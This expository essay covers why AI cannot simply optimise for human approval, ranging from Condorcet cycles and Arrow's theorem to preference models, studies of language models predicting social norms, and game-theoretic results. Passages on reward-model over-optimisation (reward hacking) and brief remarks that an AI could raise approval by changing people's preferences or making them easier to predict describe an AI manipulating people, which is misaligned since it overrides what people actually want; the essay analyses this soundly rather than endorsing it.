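The limits so far come from wishes that conflict. "What people value" may also fail to pick out any single best option, even when every person involved has clear preferences. The Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, found the standard example. Suppose three judges rank three novels, A, B and C:

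| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | A | B | C |
| Judge 2 | B | C | A |
| Judge 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose three judges are awarding a prize to one of three novels, A, B and C. Judges 1 and 3 prefer A to B, judges 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and judges 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Whichever novel wins, two of the three judges would have preferred the same other novel. The majority therefore has no favourite, and a preference model, which predicts people's choices from their past ones, couldn't find one even if it forecast all three ballots perfectly.

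Suppose most judges prefer book A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. If they vote on two books at a time, with the winner facing the third, the order of the votes decides the result. C wins if the first vote is between A and B, A wins if it is between B and C, and B wins if it is between A and C. Whoever sets the order can choose the winner without changing anyone's mind, and a human chair can do this as easily as a machine.

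One might hope that a cleverer voting rule would solve the problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the middle of the twentieth century that none can solve it completely. His theorem is about rules that turn individual rankings into a group ranking. If there are at least three options and at least two voters, but not infinitely many, no rule meets all of these conditions:

1. It works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
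2. The group ranking is consistent, so that if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C.
3. If every voter prefers A to B, the group ranking puts A above B.
4. The group's order of A and B depends only on how each voter orders those two, and not on where anyone puts C.
5. There is no dictator, meaning a voter whose preferences always prevail whatever the others want.

Majority voting broke the second condition in the example above. Awarding points avoids cycles but breaks the fourth condition. Suppose each of five judges gives 2 points to their first choice, 1 to their second and 0 to their third. Three judges rank the books A, B, C, and two rank them B, C, A. B wins by 7 points to A's 6. If the last two judges then decide that C is the worst, their order becomes B, A, C, and A wins by 8 points to 7, although nobody has changed their mind about which of A and B is better.

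Arrow's theorem limits what any rule based only on rankings can achieve, so faster computers do not help. It does not imply that every group has a cycle. For example, if the judges cared only about length, and each liked a book less the further it was from their ideal length, an odd number of judges could never produce a cycle. The theorem also doesn't cover rules that use ratings as well as rankings, though a rule that adds up ratings must assume that one judge's 7 means the same as another's.

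The theorem does not stop an AI from optimising for the novel prize either. Once the trustees have chosen a voting rule, whatever its faults, there is a definite winner, which an AI can try to predict or write. The theorem is a problem for an AI that is supposed to serve people in general. *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022) argues that since people are not aligned with one another, it will be very hard to align an AI with "humans in general". Someone would have to choose a rule for combining people's wishes, and the wishes alone do not determine which rule to choose.

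An AI could also remove a cycle by persuasion. If it persuaded judge 3 to prefer A to C while still ranking B last, A would beat both other books. But the AI would then have changed the judges' preferences rather than discovered the ones they already had.

### Can everyone have high status?

Many people hope that a rich society could avoid these limits. One proposal is to create more contests. Five people could each win one of five contests, and all five would be satisfied if each cared most about the contest they won. AI might help by finding people a niche and others to share it with. Frank's view that local rank matters most supports this proposal, since a village chess champion may hardly think about the world champion.

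Very fast minds might split into separate societies. For a mind running a billion times faster than ours, light would travel only about a foot in what felt like a second. Messages between distant places would seem so slow that each place might develop its own hierarchy.

However, people also rank the contests. If everyone agrees that the chess title matters more than the darts title, the darts champion knows that their title ranks lower. People also cannot always choose whom they compare themselves with, so joining a new club may not stop them comparing themselves with their relatives. Frank cites a study by the economists David Neumark and Andrew Postlewaite, in which a woman whose sister's husband earned more than her own was 16 to 25 per cent more likely than others to look for paid work.

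Esteem that does not depend on rank is more promising. *Six Struggles Surrounding Status*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, distinguishes status, a widely shared estimate of a person, from being liked by particular people, who may like someone much more than others of similar status. If five people each come to respect the other four, there are 20 cases of respect where there might have been none. The total is not fixed, so an AI could help increase it, perhaps by introducing people who would get on. Time still limits how far it can grow, because respect takes attention. Such respect also won't satisfy someone who specifically wants to be first.

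People might instead come to care less about rank. If the prize in the two-novelist example were worth only 3 to each novelist, help would increase a novelist's expected winnings by 1.5, and neither would pay 2 for it. But this may work only if nearly everyone comes to care less. Amegashie (2024) finds in a model of contests that when a few people become more status-conscious and try harder, less status-conscious people respond. Frank adds that races have causes other than envy. Parents who do not care how their house compares with others may still have to match their neighbours' spending, because cheaper areas have worse schools.

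It also matters who does the persuading. One person who replied to Goetz was keen to persuade others to find happiness in activities where everyone can gain, but did not want an AI to run the campaign.

In "Rubber Souls", the writer Bjartus Tomas suggests creating artificial people to occupy the bottom of the hierarchy. They would have no moral worth, perhaps because they were not conscious, so nobody would suffer by being there. On Moldovanu and colleagues' measure, adding five artificial people in a single class below the five novelists would raise the novelists' scores from 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 to 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. Even the lowest human would then have a positive score, but the total would still be zero because the artificial people would score −5 each.

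But the gaps between the novelists stay the same, so anyone who wanted to outrank a fellow novelist is no better off. The new arrivals also might not count as people to outrank. One critic remarked that we already have such an underclass in machines, and few people feel important because they outrank a machine. To make people feel superior, the artificial people would probably have to be much more like us. But the more like us they were, the harder it would be to feel sure that they had no moral worth, which the proposal requires.

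### Limits on the goal and limits on AI

Some of these limits would remain even if the optimiser knew everything and never made a mistake. It still could not rank each of two people above the other, raise the total of everyone's rank or find a majority favourite in Condorcet's example. These limits come from the objective, so they apply equally to a government, a prize committee or a school that tries to make every pupil above average. None of them prevents an AI from helping one client to win. A perfect optimiser would not misforecast judges' votes or have blind spots like KataGo's, so those are limits on AI, and engineers may reduce them.

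The two novelists' race belongs in neither group. There is an outcome they both prefer, but they miss it because each decides alone. If they could make a binding agreement not to buy help, each would get 5 instead of 3. An AI they both trusted might even enforce the agreement by refusing to help either one, although the company that owned it would lose 4 in sales.

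## Learning what people approve of

To forecast the judges' votes more accurately, engineers mainly use preference models, which they fit to people's past choices or ratings.

### From choices to scores

A judge who marks novels out of ten may be generous on Monday and strict on Friday. She will probably find it easier to say which of two novels she prefers, so developers often collect comparisons. The preference model gives each novel a score, and a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 converts the gap between two scores into a probability. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, describe it as the standard model of people's choices in training on human feedback. If novel A scores *a* and novel B scores *b*, then

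probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b*)))

where exp(*x*) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. Equal scores give a probability of one half. Suppose judges choose A over B 75% of the time, which is odds of 3 to 1. The gap that fits is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1, because exp(−1.1) is about 1/3 and 1 / (1 + 1/3) is 3/4. If judges also choose B over C 75% of the time, C is another 1.1 lower. The gap between A and C is then 2.2, so the model predicts that judges will choose A over C 90% of the time, even if nobody has compared those two books.

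A computer finds the scores by repeated correction:

1. The model scores both items in a pair that somebody has already compared.
2. The formula turns the gap into the probability of the choice that the person actually made.
3. The computer takes minus the logarithm of that probability. This number, the loss, is small if the model expected the choice and large if it did not.
4. The computer adjusts the model slightly to reduce the loss, and moves on to more pairs.

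Suppose A wins three comparisons out of four. The average loss is 0.69 with a gap of 0, 0.56 with a gap of 1.1, and 0.80 with a gap of 3. The loss is highest at 3 because the model assigns A a near-certain chance of winning, so the one comparison A doesn't win adds a large penalty. The fitting therefore settles on a gap of 1.1.

To score text, developers usually take a language model and add an output that produces a single number. The resulting model can score a novel that no judge has read, which a ranking of past winners cannot do.

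The formula assumes that all items can be ranked on one scale from worst to best. In Condorcet's example, where the majority's preferences run in a circle, the best-fitting scores are all equal. The model therefore predicts an even split on each pair, although the real split is two to one. Scoring the books separately for each judge would avoid this, but it would require enough data on each judge.

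### Predicting the average opinion

General-purpose language models can predict some kinds of approval without any such fitting. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) combined 37 everyday behaviours, such as laughing or reading, with 15 situations, such as a church or a job interview, to make 555 scenarios. A group of people in the United States, coincidentally also 555, each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, to predict the average rating for every scenario. They asked five times and averaged the answers.

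GPT-4.5's predictions missed the true average by 0.68 points on average, and all 555 participants had larger average errors. Participants could only answer in whole numbers, which put them at a slight disadvantage. When the researchers rounded GPT-4.5's predictions too, two participants beat it. Three models released later in 2025 did nearly as well as GPT-4.5.

| Model | Average error (points) | Participants beaten | Participants beaten after rounding |
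|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

Awarding a prize depends only on how the entries are ranked, and GPT-5 ranked the scenarios better than GPT-4.5 did, even though its numbers were further off. In *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini overrate facial attractiveness compared to human judges*, Dolan (2026) similarly reports that models rank faces well but rate them too highly.

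GPT-4.5's worst error was about waving to a friend in one's own room, where it predicted a rating of 3.0 and people gave 7.7. The later models were all within about 1.1 points on that scenario, but the four models shared other errors. They all predicted that people would find kissing at the cinema more acceptable than people did, and mumbling there less acceptable. Strimling and colleagues suggest that books and films show too many couples kissing in cinemas, and that "mumble" sounds rude although it is the considerate way to talk during a film. Across all 555 scenarios, the correlations between different models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 a perfect match.

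Häggström (2025), in *LLM knowledge of social norms*, calls the game rigged in favour of humans, because people's own opinions define the right answers. But the test also favoured the models, because they predicted the average rating while participants gave their own. A participant who knew that most people dislike kissing at the cinema, but saw nothing wrong with it herself, might rate it 9 and be counted as badly mistaken. Strimling and colleagues reply that people rating appropriateness mostly report what they think the shared standard is. That is plausible for laughing at a job interview, but less so for behaviour that people disagree about.

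*Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), by the same group, removed the mismatch by having both 320 people and six models estimate the norm. The models still clearly beat the average person. Many people gave extreme answers even though they were supposed to estimate an average. But their errors differed from person to person, so averaging many people's estimates greatly improved accuracy, while averaging several models' estimates helped little. Combining people's and models' estimates gave the most accurate results.

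The average of many people's guesses can be more accurate than the average of many models' guesses, even if each model is more accurate than each person. Suppose 25 people each miss by about 2 points, and their errors are unrelated. Their average will miss by about 2/√25, or 0.4. If 25 models each miss by only 1 point, but their errors have a correlation of 0.5, their average will still miss by about 0.7, because averaging cannot remove the error they share. Real people share some errors too, so the crowd's advantage would be smaller. A publisher trying to guess the winner of the novel prize should therefore probably ask both a model and several well-read people.

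Models may be good at estimating what people think on average because they learned from text by so many people. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* discusses the view that a language model is a distilled form of crowdsourcing. *From Fallback to Frontline* argues that models can estimate a group's overall opinion better than its members can, because a single member's estimate varies more and is harder to separate from that person's own view.

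### Other societies and particular people

These results were for the United States, which appears often in the text that models learn from. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) compared predictions by GPT-5 and three models from 2026 with ratings of 150 scenarios by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. Within a typical society, the models' predictions had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with the real average ratings. The models were much worse at predicting which societies would accept a given behaviour more than others, with an average correlation of only 0.23 to 0.33. The differences they predicted between societies were less than half the real size.

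The models did best on kissing and flirting and worst on ordinary acts such as talking, perhaps because people write more about how cultures differ on sex and vulgarity. When the researchers named no society, the models' answers were closest to those for the United States or, in one case, Australia. The survey samples were mostly students, but asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely helped.

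Prize judges are also harder to predict than a whole society because there are only five of them, so their individual quirks don't cancel out as they would among thousands of people. Researchers study this problem with "digital twins", which are language models given a record of one person's answers and asked to answer new questions as that person would. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) gives the results of a well-known attempt by J. S. Park and colleagues. They divided each twin's accuracy by the rate at which the real person gave the same answers when asked again, so a score of 1 means that the twin matched the person's answers as often as the person repeated them. Twins built from interviews and surveys scored 0.86 on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. Twins given only demographic facts scored 0.74, and the scores on economic games were only 0.66.

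Another project gave its twins more than 500 answers per person. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that the twins predicted 71.7% of new answers correctly, which was 87.7% of the human benchmark, but reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects researchers looked for. High accuracy can also be misleading. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), twins with full personal records had an accuracy of 0.748, compared with 0.746 for twins with demographics only and 0.629 for random answers. The full records did improve the correlation with people's real answers, though it remained modest.

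A digital twin that treats everybody as average will seldom be far wrong, because most people are close to average on most questions. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (November 2026) found this pattern in a test of personality questionnaires. Many models had low average errors but stayed close to what they would have guessed about anyone. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, though a limited one. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) suggests that the main limit is how models use personal information, since adding more of it does not reliably help. If so, better methods may improve the twins considerably. For now, a forecaster who knows a judge's age, education and nationality may gain little from also giving a model the judge's answers to hundreds of survey questions, though the judge's past votes on novels might be more useful.

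### Learning what counts as status

People learn what their own community honours, although communities honour very different things. *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* argues that this ability is remarkable. The markers of status may be money, technical skill, citations or military success, yet people still recognise it, and some plan decades of their lives around careers that did not exist when human brains evolved. The essay concludes from this that evolution gave people a bias towards learning an abstract concept of status and tied their motivation to it.

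One commenter doubts that people need a concept of status. Someone may want to sit at the cool kids' table at lunch and dream of being a film star at dinner without connecting the two. His brain might simply reward the thought of being liked. Another commenter thinks that status is useful for so many purposes that people would learn to seek it anyway. Explaining behaviour by status also risks circularity. If a man sees his friends, we can say he wants standing among them, and if he works late, we can say he wants a promotion. The essay concedes that we may be using "status" to mean only the motives that happened to carry over into modern life.

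The objections are mainly about how the human mind learns markers of status. Whatever the mechanism, people do learn local markers by watching whom others respect, so the information is available to learn from. This makes it less likely that the variety of markers alone would prevent a machine from learning them. A machine still may not learn them as well as people do, because evolution may have given people a head start that a language model lacks.

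Models seem to have learned some general rules of reputation. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, researchers asked 21 models whether a person was good or bad after that person had helped or refused to help someone else. All but one model judged people good if they helped a good person and bad if they refused. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Right and Wrong* that social intelligence also depends on anticipating who will enforce a norm and how, for example through public shame or imprisonment.

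*How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies* reports that people everywhere care about not harming others and about dignity on formal occasions, but express these concerns differently. The results of Eriksson and colleagues suggest that models have learned the shared concerns better than the local variations. However, a person who has lived in only one society might do no better across 90. A fairer comparison with human ability would give the model a long record of who respects whom in one unfamiliar community, then ask it to predict who will gain status.

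The essay is also about wanting status, but a machine does not need to want status to predict what people approve of. It could know exactly what readers honour in a novelist without wishing to be honoured itself. Häggström similarly points out that knowing norms is different from being inclined to follow them.

### Today's norm and the next change

Defenders of the claim rely mainly on the fact that audiences revise their standards. A model can predict present standards very accurately and still be useless for predicting how they will change. If one standard in twenty changes each year, a forecaster who always predicts no change will be right 95% of the time but miss every change.

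Eriksson and colleagues also tested whether the models could estimate how ratings had changed over time. They compared ratings of 120 scenarios in 26 societies from 2000–2003 with ratings from 2023–2024, and asked the models to estimate the present average and the average twenty years earlier. GPT-5 got the direction of change right in 52% of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 46% and Claude Opus 4.6 in 50%. Always guessing that a behaviour had become more acceptable would have been right 56% of the time. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did better, at 65%, but it greatly underestimated the size of the changes.

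This is a poor result, especially as the changes had already happened and the models could have read about them. The surveys used different people, so some of the apparent changes may reflect who answered. Still, there is a large gap between predicting an American norm to within a point and guessing the direction of change about as well as a coin toss, even before people start reacting to the forecasts.

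Science offers a more direct test of forecasting who will gain standing, because citations are public. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a preference model called Scientific Judge. Its developers trained it to pick the more cited of two papers from their titles and abstracts. They then used its scores to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose research ideas. The method is the same as for novels, with the scientific community in place of the judges.

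A model can predict citations using features that have little to do with good taste. *How Do LLMs Encode Scientific Quality?* (2026) examined which features inside a language model helped predict how highly cited a paper was. These included whether the paper was a literature review, how much jargon it used and whether it mentioned popular technologies such as cloud computing or Hadoop, a system for processing large amounts of data. A model that learned to rate papers on Hadoop highly when Hadoop was popular would need new data to learn that it no longer was.

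### Pushing too hard on a preference model

A system that tried to maximise predicted citations might produce many literature reviews full of fashionable terms. Its predicted citations would rise while scientists' opinion of its work fell. Researchers call this over-optimisation, an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the original measurements at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a large preference model in place of people and treated its scores as real approval. They trained smaller preference models on its choices, then had a language model write *n* answers to each prompt and kept the answer that a small preference model scored highest. As *n* grew, the small model's score kept rising, but the large model's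 score peaked and then fell.

They found that real approval followed the formula *R* = *d*(α − β*d*). Here *d* measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the language model would normally write, and equals the square root of ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. The number α represents the early benefit of selection and β the growing damage, so approval peaks at *d* = α/(2β). The table applies the formula to novel drafts, using the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.2.

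| Drafts to choose from | *d* | Real approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 120 | 1.95 | 1.19 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 1.02 |

With these values, the best-scoring draft out of a million would please the judges less than the best-scoring one out of 120. So a preference model may be good enough to pick a likely winner from a normal year's entries but bad at choosing among a million machine-written novels. Training the language model to produce high-scoring answers, instead of selecting from its answers, also led to a rise and then a fall.

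Part of the explanation is luck. If a preference model's score is quality plus random error, the highest scorers will tend to be those with lucky errors. Where quality and error vary equally, and both follow a bell curve, a draft that scores 2 points above average will on average be only 1 point better. This makes the gains smaller than they look, but cannot by itself make approval fall. For that, the model's errors must get worse at the extremes. For example, if the judges have often chosen long novels, a model may learn that longer is better. This works for ordinary books, but a system that pushes it far enough will submit 3,000 pages. (A system that can influence its audience might also raise approval by changing what people like, which is a different problem.)

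Aouad and colleagues studied how much it helps to add more data. In place of people, they used a newer preference model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained smaller preference models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The highest real approval they could reach grew very slowly, roughly in line with √(ln *M*), where *M* is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln *M*) from about 2.5 to 3.6, and another rise of the same size would take about 1.2 billion comparisons.

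The researchers also proved an upper limit of this form in a simplified model where the quality of answers follows a bell curve. *M* comparisons can involve at most 2*M* different answers, and the system learns nothing about the rest. It can therefore do no better than the best of those 2*M*, and the highest of many draws from a bell curve rises very slowly as the number of draws increases. It follows that developers should match how strongly they optimise to how much data they have. The pattern held when the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the comparison labels.

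Both sets of experiments used a model in place of people, so they show how one model fails to copy another. Real people are less consistent and can change their minds, which probably makes the problem harder. Developers can collect new comparisons from people and retrain, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this only slows over-optimisation and each round brings a smaller gain.

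A literary prize provides very little of this data. If the judges choose one winner from 120 books and announce nothing else, each year yields 119 comparisons, and ten years yield 1,190. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that their preference models were hardly better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A machine trained to write the winning novel would have to learn mostly from other evidence, such as reviews, sales and the judges' own books.

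## Whether people can defeat prediction by changing the game

Better data would help a machine forecast the prize judges' decisions, but the judges may respond by voting unpredictably, or by reading the forecast and choosing something else. Some organisers have rewritten their rules to exclude AI. Game theory gives the best support for the claim that people can defeat prediction, because it has exact results about players who don't want an opponent to predict them.

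### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, a person and a predictor each show one side of a coin at the same moment. The predictor wins 1 from the person if the sides match and loses 1 to the person if they differ.

If the person shows heads and tails equally often and in no pattern, the predictor wins half the rounds and loses half, so its average gain is 0, however intelligent it is. If the person shows heads 60% of the time, a predictor that always shows heads gains an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 a round. The only Nash equilibrium is for both players to choose heads or tails at random with equal probability.

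People find it hard to mix their choices evenly without help. In the 1950s, D. W. Hagelbarger built a machine that looked for patterns in its opponents' choices, and it won 5,218 of 9,795 rounds, or 53%. The gain was small, about 0.07 a round, but far too consistent to be luck. Tian, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Beating humans in a penny-matching game by leveraging cognitive hierarchy theory*, did better by modelling how people reason. The simplest player in their model expects the opponent to repeat the last move, a player one level up expects the opponent to reason that way, and so on. Their program estimated each person's level and how often they changed level after a win or a loss. It beat 27 of 30 volunteers.

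Competition may make people less predictable. *Toward an Origin of Human Randomness* (2026) measured the complexity of people's choices in rock-paper-scissors. The highest score against a random number generator was 84. A few sequences played against another person scored higher, but most scored below 84. The study had only nine participants, so this is weak evidence at most.

But people don't have to generate randomness in their heads, because they can toss a coin. Pavlovic, Seidel and Yahia (2015), in *Testing Randomness by Matching Pennies*, point out that randomising your own moves can be easy, while detecting that an opponent's moves are not random can be arbitrarily hard. The player may not need a toss for every round. *When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (2015) proves that an opponent could exploit anyone who used fewer random bits than there were rounds, but only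 if one-way functions did not exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most cryptography assumes that they exist.

People can make themselves unpredictable by choosing at random, and no future AI will change that. In matching pennies they lose nothing by doing so, because heads is worth no more than tails. A judge who thinks one novel deserves 10 and another deserves 6 would give up 2 points on average by tossing a coin between them. If the judges drew the winner at random from all 120 entries, no machine could name it in advance more than once in 120 years on average, but readers would have no reason to respect the winner. The judges confer status because their choices depend on the books, and a machine might learn whatever those choices depend on.

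### Ismail's impossibility theorem

Matching pennies is a zero-sum game. Mehmet Ismail, of King's College London, argues from a game where players can also gain by cooperating. His *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) proves that four assumptions about a human and a machine cannot all be true. In the revision of November 2023, they are:

- **Superhuman machine.** The machine outperforms the human in at least one game, and the human outperforms it in none. In every game there is also some human strategy against which the machine earns at least what people earn on average.
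- **Access to the machine's strategy.** At every point in every game, the human can take the machine's strategy as given, much as if they were consulting a chess engine during play.
- **Rationality.** The human chooses whichever strategy earns them the most against the machine's strategy.
- **Strategic unpredictability.** Whatever strategy the machine predicts, the human is free to choose a different one.

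The two sides play each game in both roles. One side outperforms the other if it has a strategy that lets it earn more than the other over the whole contest.

The proof uses the centipede game, in which two players take turns to stop or continue. Here are the payoffs in a version with 20 decisions:

| Where the game stops | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Decision 1 (player 1) | 2 | 1 |
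| Decision 2 (player 2) | 1 | 4 |
| Decision 3 (player 1) | 4 | 3 |
| Decision 4 (player 2) | 3 | 6 |
| ... | ... | ... |
| Decision 19 (player 1) | 20 | 19 |
| Decision 20 (player 2) | 19 | 22 |
| Nobody stops | 22 | 21 |

The argument goes as follows:

1. Player 2 would stop at decision 20, because 22 is more than 21. Expecting this, player 1 would stop at decision 19, and the same reasoning leads back to decision 1, where the players get 2 and 1. But in experiments people have continued, on average, through at least 40% of the decisions. In this game that is worth about 8.5 to each player, so a machine that stopped at once would earn less than people do and would not be superhuman.
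2. Suppose the machine moves first and stops at once more than 75% of the time. It earns at most 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 22 = 7, which is still too little. It must therefore continue at least a quarter of the time.
3. The human knows the machine's strategy and makes the best reply. The machine cannot have prepared its own best reply to that, because the only way for both to be making best replies is to stop at decision 1.
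4. Whoever stops the game earns more than the other player. If the machine, as player 1, plans to stop at decision 15, the human stops at decision 14 and gets 16 to its 13. If the machine, as player 2, plans to stop at decision 16, the human stops at decision 15 and gets 16 to its 15. The human outperforms the machine, which contradicts the first assumption.

Ismail also shows that any three of the assumptions are compatible. (He puts the human average higher and says that six decisions are enough. He seems to have counted one player's turns where the experiments counted both players' turns. With the lower average, the second step needs a game of more than ten decisions.)

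The fourth step has a gap, because the machine may randomise. Suppose it tosses a coin at its first turn, stops if the coin lands heads, and otherwise never stops. The human's best reply is to keep the game going as long as possible, stopping only at decision 20 when playing second. Over one game in each role, the human and the machine then average 23 points each, so the human does not outscore the machine. The human could outscore it by stopping at the first opportunity in both games, but would then average only 4.5 points to the machine's 2.5. In the 2023 version, that counts as outperforming the machine, so the theorem still holds, but a rational human would prefer to average 23 points.

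The first version, *Political economy of superhuman AI* (2022), compared what the two sides earn, and under that definition the tie would still be a tie. It also had experts judge whether the machine played worse than an average person, whereas the revision uses measured payoffs. Instead of strategic unpredictability, the 2022 version assumed "Freedom of the Mind", which forbids the machine to make a digital copy of the human's brain. It recommended strictly regulating such copying and giving wide access to research on superhuman AI. In 2023, Ismail recommended controlling access to certain human data and letting selected researchers study the machines. The journal version, *Exploring the constraints on artificial general intelligence* (2024), renames the access assumption "Machine Strategy". It also argues that an AI must be superhuman in non-zero-sum games to be general.

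For real people and real AI, access is the least plausible assumption. Companies usually keep their best models' internal numbers secret, and even someone who had them could not work out what the model would do next. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, argues that nobody can consistently predict the exact actions of a system smarter than they are, even if they know its goals. Partial access may not be enough. When the poker program Libratus played leading professionals in 2017, each evening its developers gave them a record of every hand it had held. The professionals still lost by a wide margin, according to a developer interview quoted by Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) in *AI Finds A Way*.

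Strategic unpredictability is easier to accept, since it only requires that people can depart from a prediction. Hagelbarger's opponents were also free to do that, but they often did what was predicted.

The proof would be the same if a second machine took the human's place, so the theorem isn't specific to people. A machine could also win the novel prize every year without being superhuman in Ismail's sense, because being outperformed in a single game of any kind disqualifies it.

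### Forecasts that change what they forecast

People can read a machine's forecasts even if they cannot see its strategy. If a newspaper names the favourite for the novel prize, the judges may warm to the book or turn against it. In 1954, the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately the social scientist Herbert Simon, showed that under fairly mild conditions a public forecast can come true even when people react to it. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) lists their papers among the forerunners of current research on machine learning.

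Suppose a forecaster announces that a share *p* of people will adopt a fashion. People dislike wearing what everyone else wears, so the share who actually adopt it is 0.8 − 0.6*p*. If the forecast is 0, 80% adopt it, and if the forecast is 1, only 20% do, so both forecasts are self-defeating. But a forecast of 0.5 comes true, because 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5.

The same result holds for other numbers, as long as the actual share changes without jumps as the forecast rises from 0 to 1. The actual share can't be lower than a forecast of 0 or higher than a forecast of 1, so the two must be equal at some point in that range. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon relied on a more general version of this argument.

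A forecaster who did not know the formula could find 0.5 by trial and error, each time announcing the share that followed the previous forecast. The second column of the table shows this process, starting from 0.8. The third column assumes a stronger reaction, 1.1 − 1.2*p*, with shares kept between 0 and 1. A forecast of 0.5 would also come true with this reaction.

| Forecast | Reaction 0.8 − 0.6*p* | Reaction 1.1 − 1.2*p* |
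|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2nd | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| 3rd | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| 4th | 0.44 | 0 |
| 5th | 0.54 | 1 |
| 6th | 0.48 | 0 |

With the weaker reaction, each error is 0.6 times the size of the last, so the forecasts settle on 0.5. With the stronger one, each error is 1.2 times the size of the last, until the forecasts alternate forever between nobody and everybody. If the reaction is one-for-one, as with 1 − *p*, the errors stay the same size.

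People who react strongly enough can therefore defeat a forecaster who keeps repeating the last result, but a more careful forecaster is much harder to defeat. If the forecaster moves only halfway towards each new result, the forecasts under the stronger reaction go from 0.80 to 0.47 and then to 0.503. A forecaster who has learned the formula can announce 0.5 immediately.

The judges could do better by reacting abruptly to the forecast. If they resolved never to choose the published favourite, no public forecast that named a winner could come true. The forecaster could still keep the name private, or publish even odds on the two leading books, though such odds might be accurate but would tell readers little. The judges would also have to reject the best book whenever the forecaster named it. A publisher who knew about their resolution could eliminate a rival's novel by getting the forecaster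 to call it the favourite.

If people copy a forecast instead of avoiding it, several forecasts could each come true. A forecaster who chooses among them also chooses the outcome.

### Retraining on people who react

Machine-learning researchers have studied the same problem since 2020 as performative prediction, in which using a model changes the data it is meant to predict. A music service that recommends a style changes what people listen to, and its developers then retrain the model on the new listening data. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data its own use produces. *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such a model does not need retraining. In the fashion example, the stable forecast is 0.5.

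*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, states the main result, which Perdomo and colleagues proved in 2020. Repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how far the data can shift when the model changes. The model's loss must be smooth and bowl-shaped. The number γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards as the model's settings move away from the best ones, and β limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the settings or the data change. In the fashion example, ε is 0.6. If the loss is half the squared error, γ and β are both 1, so the condition reduces to the one-for-one rule.

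*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) notes that convergence slows as the reaction approaches that limit. At 0.6, the forecaster's error halves in less than two rounds, but at 0.95 this takes about fourteen. If an audience's tastes meanwhile drift for other reasons, a model that needs fourteen rounds to halve its error may never catch up.

The theorem guarantees that retraining will settle if certain conditions hold. If they don't, retraining may still settle, or it may fail completely. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a case where it alternates between 0 and 1 forever, as it did with the stronger fashion reaction. Real audiences are unlikely to meet the conditions exactly, so the theorem is best read as a reason to expect trouble from strong or sudden reactions and little from weak ones.

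Stability also differs from performative optimality, which means having the lowest possible error once the model's own effects are included. A model might reduce its error by making people easier to predict.

### Followers copy and leaders flee

Fashion is an everyday example of an audience that keeps changing its standard. *Fashion, Cooperation, and Social Interactions* (2012) models it as a game between conformists, who want to match the people around them, and rebels, who want to differ. With two styles and one person of each type, the game is matching pennies, and the conformist plays the predictor's role.

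Suppose the rebel and the conformist both wear black and take turns to reconsider. The rebel changes to white, and the conformist copies. The rebel goes back to black, the conformist copies again, and they are where they started after four moves. The fashion never settles, so a forecaster who always predicted "no change" would be wrong every time. A slightly better forecaster who knew which person was which would always be right. The rebel could defeat the better forecaster by tossing a coin, but would then sometimes choose the same colour as the conformist.

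*Hipsters and the Cool* (2019) models people who want both to fit in with their group and to be somewhat unique. If they meet at random, their styles settle down. If they respond only to their neighbours in a social network, popularity usually goes through irregular cycles or follows a random walk. A forecaster can exploit a cycle even if its timing varies. In a pure random walk, past changes don't help to predict the next one, so people and machines would both have to guess.

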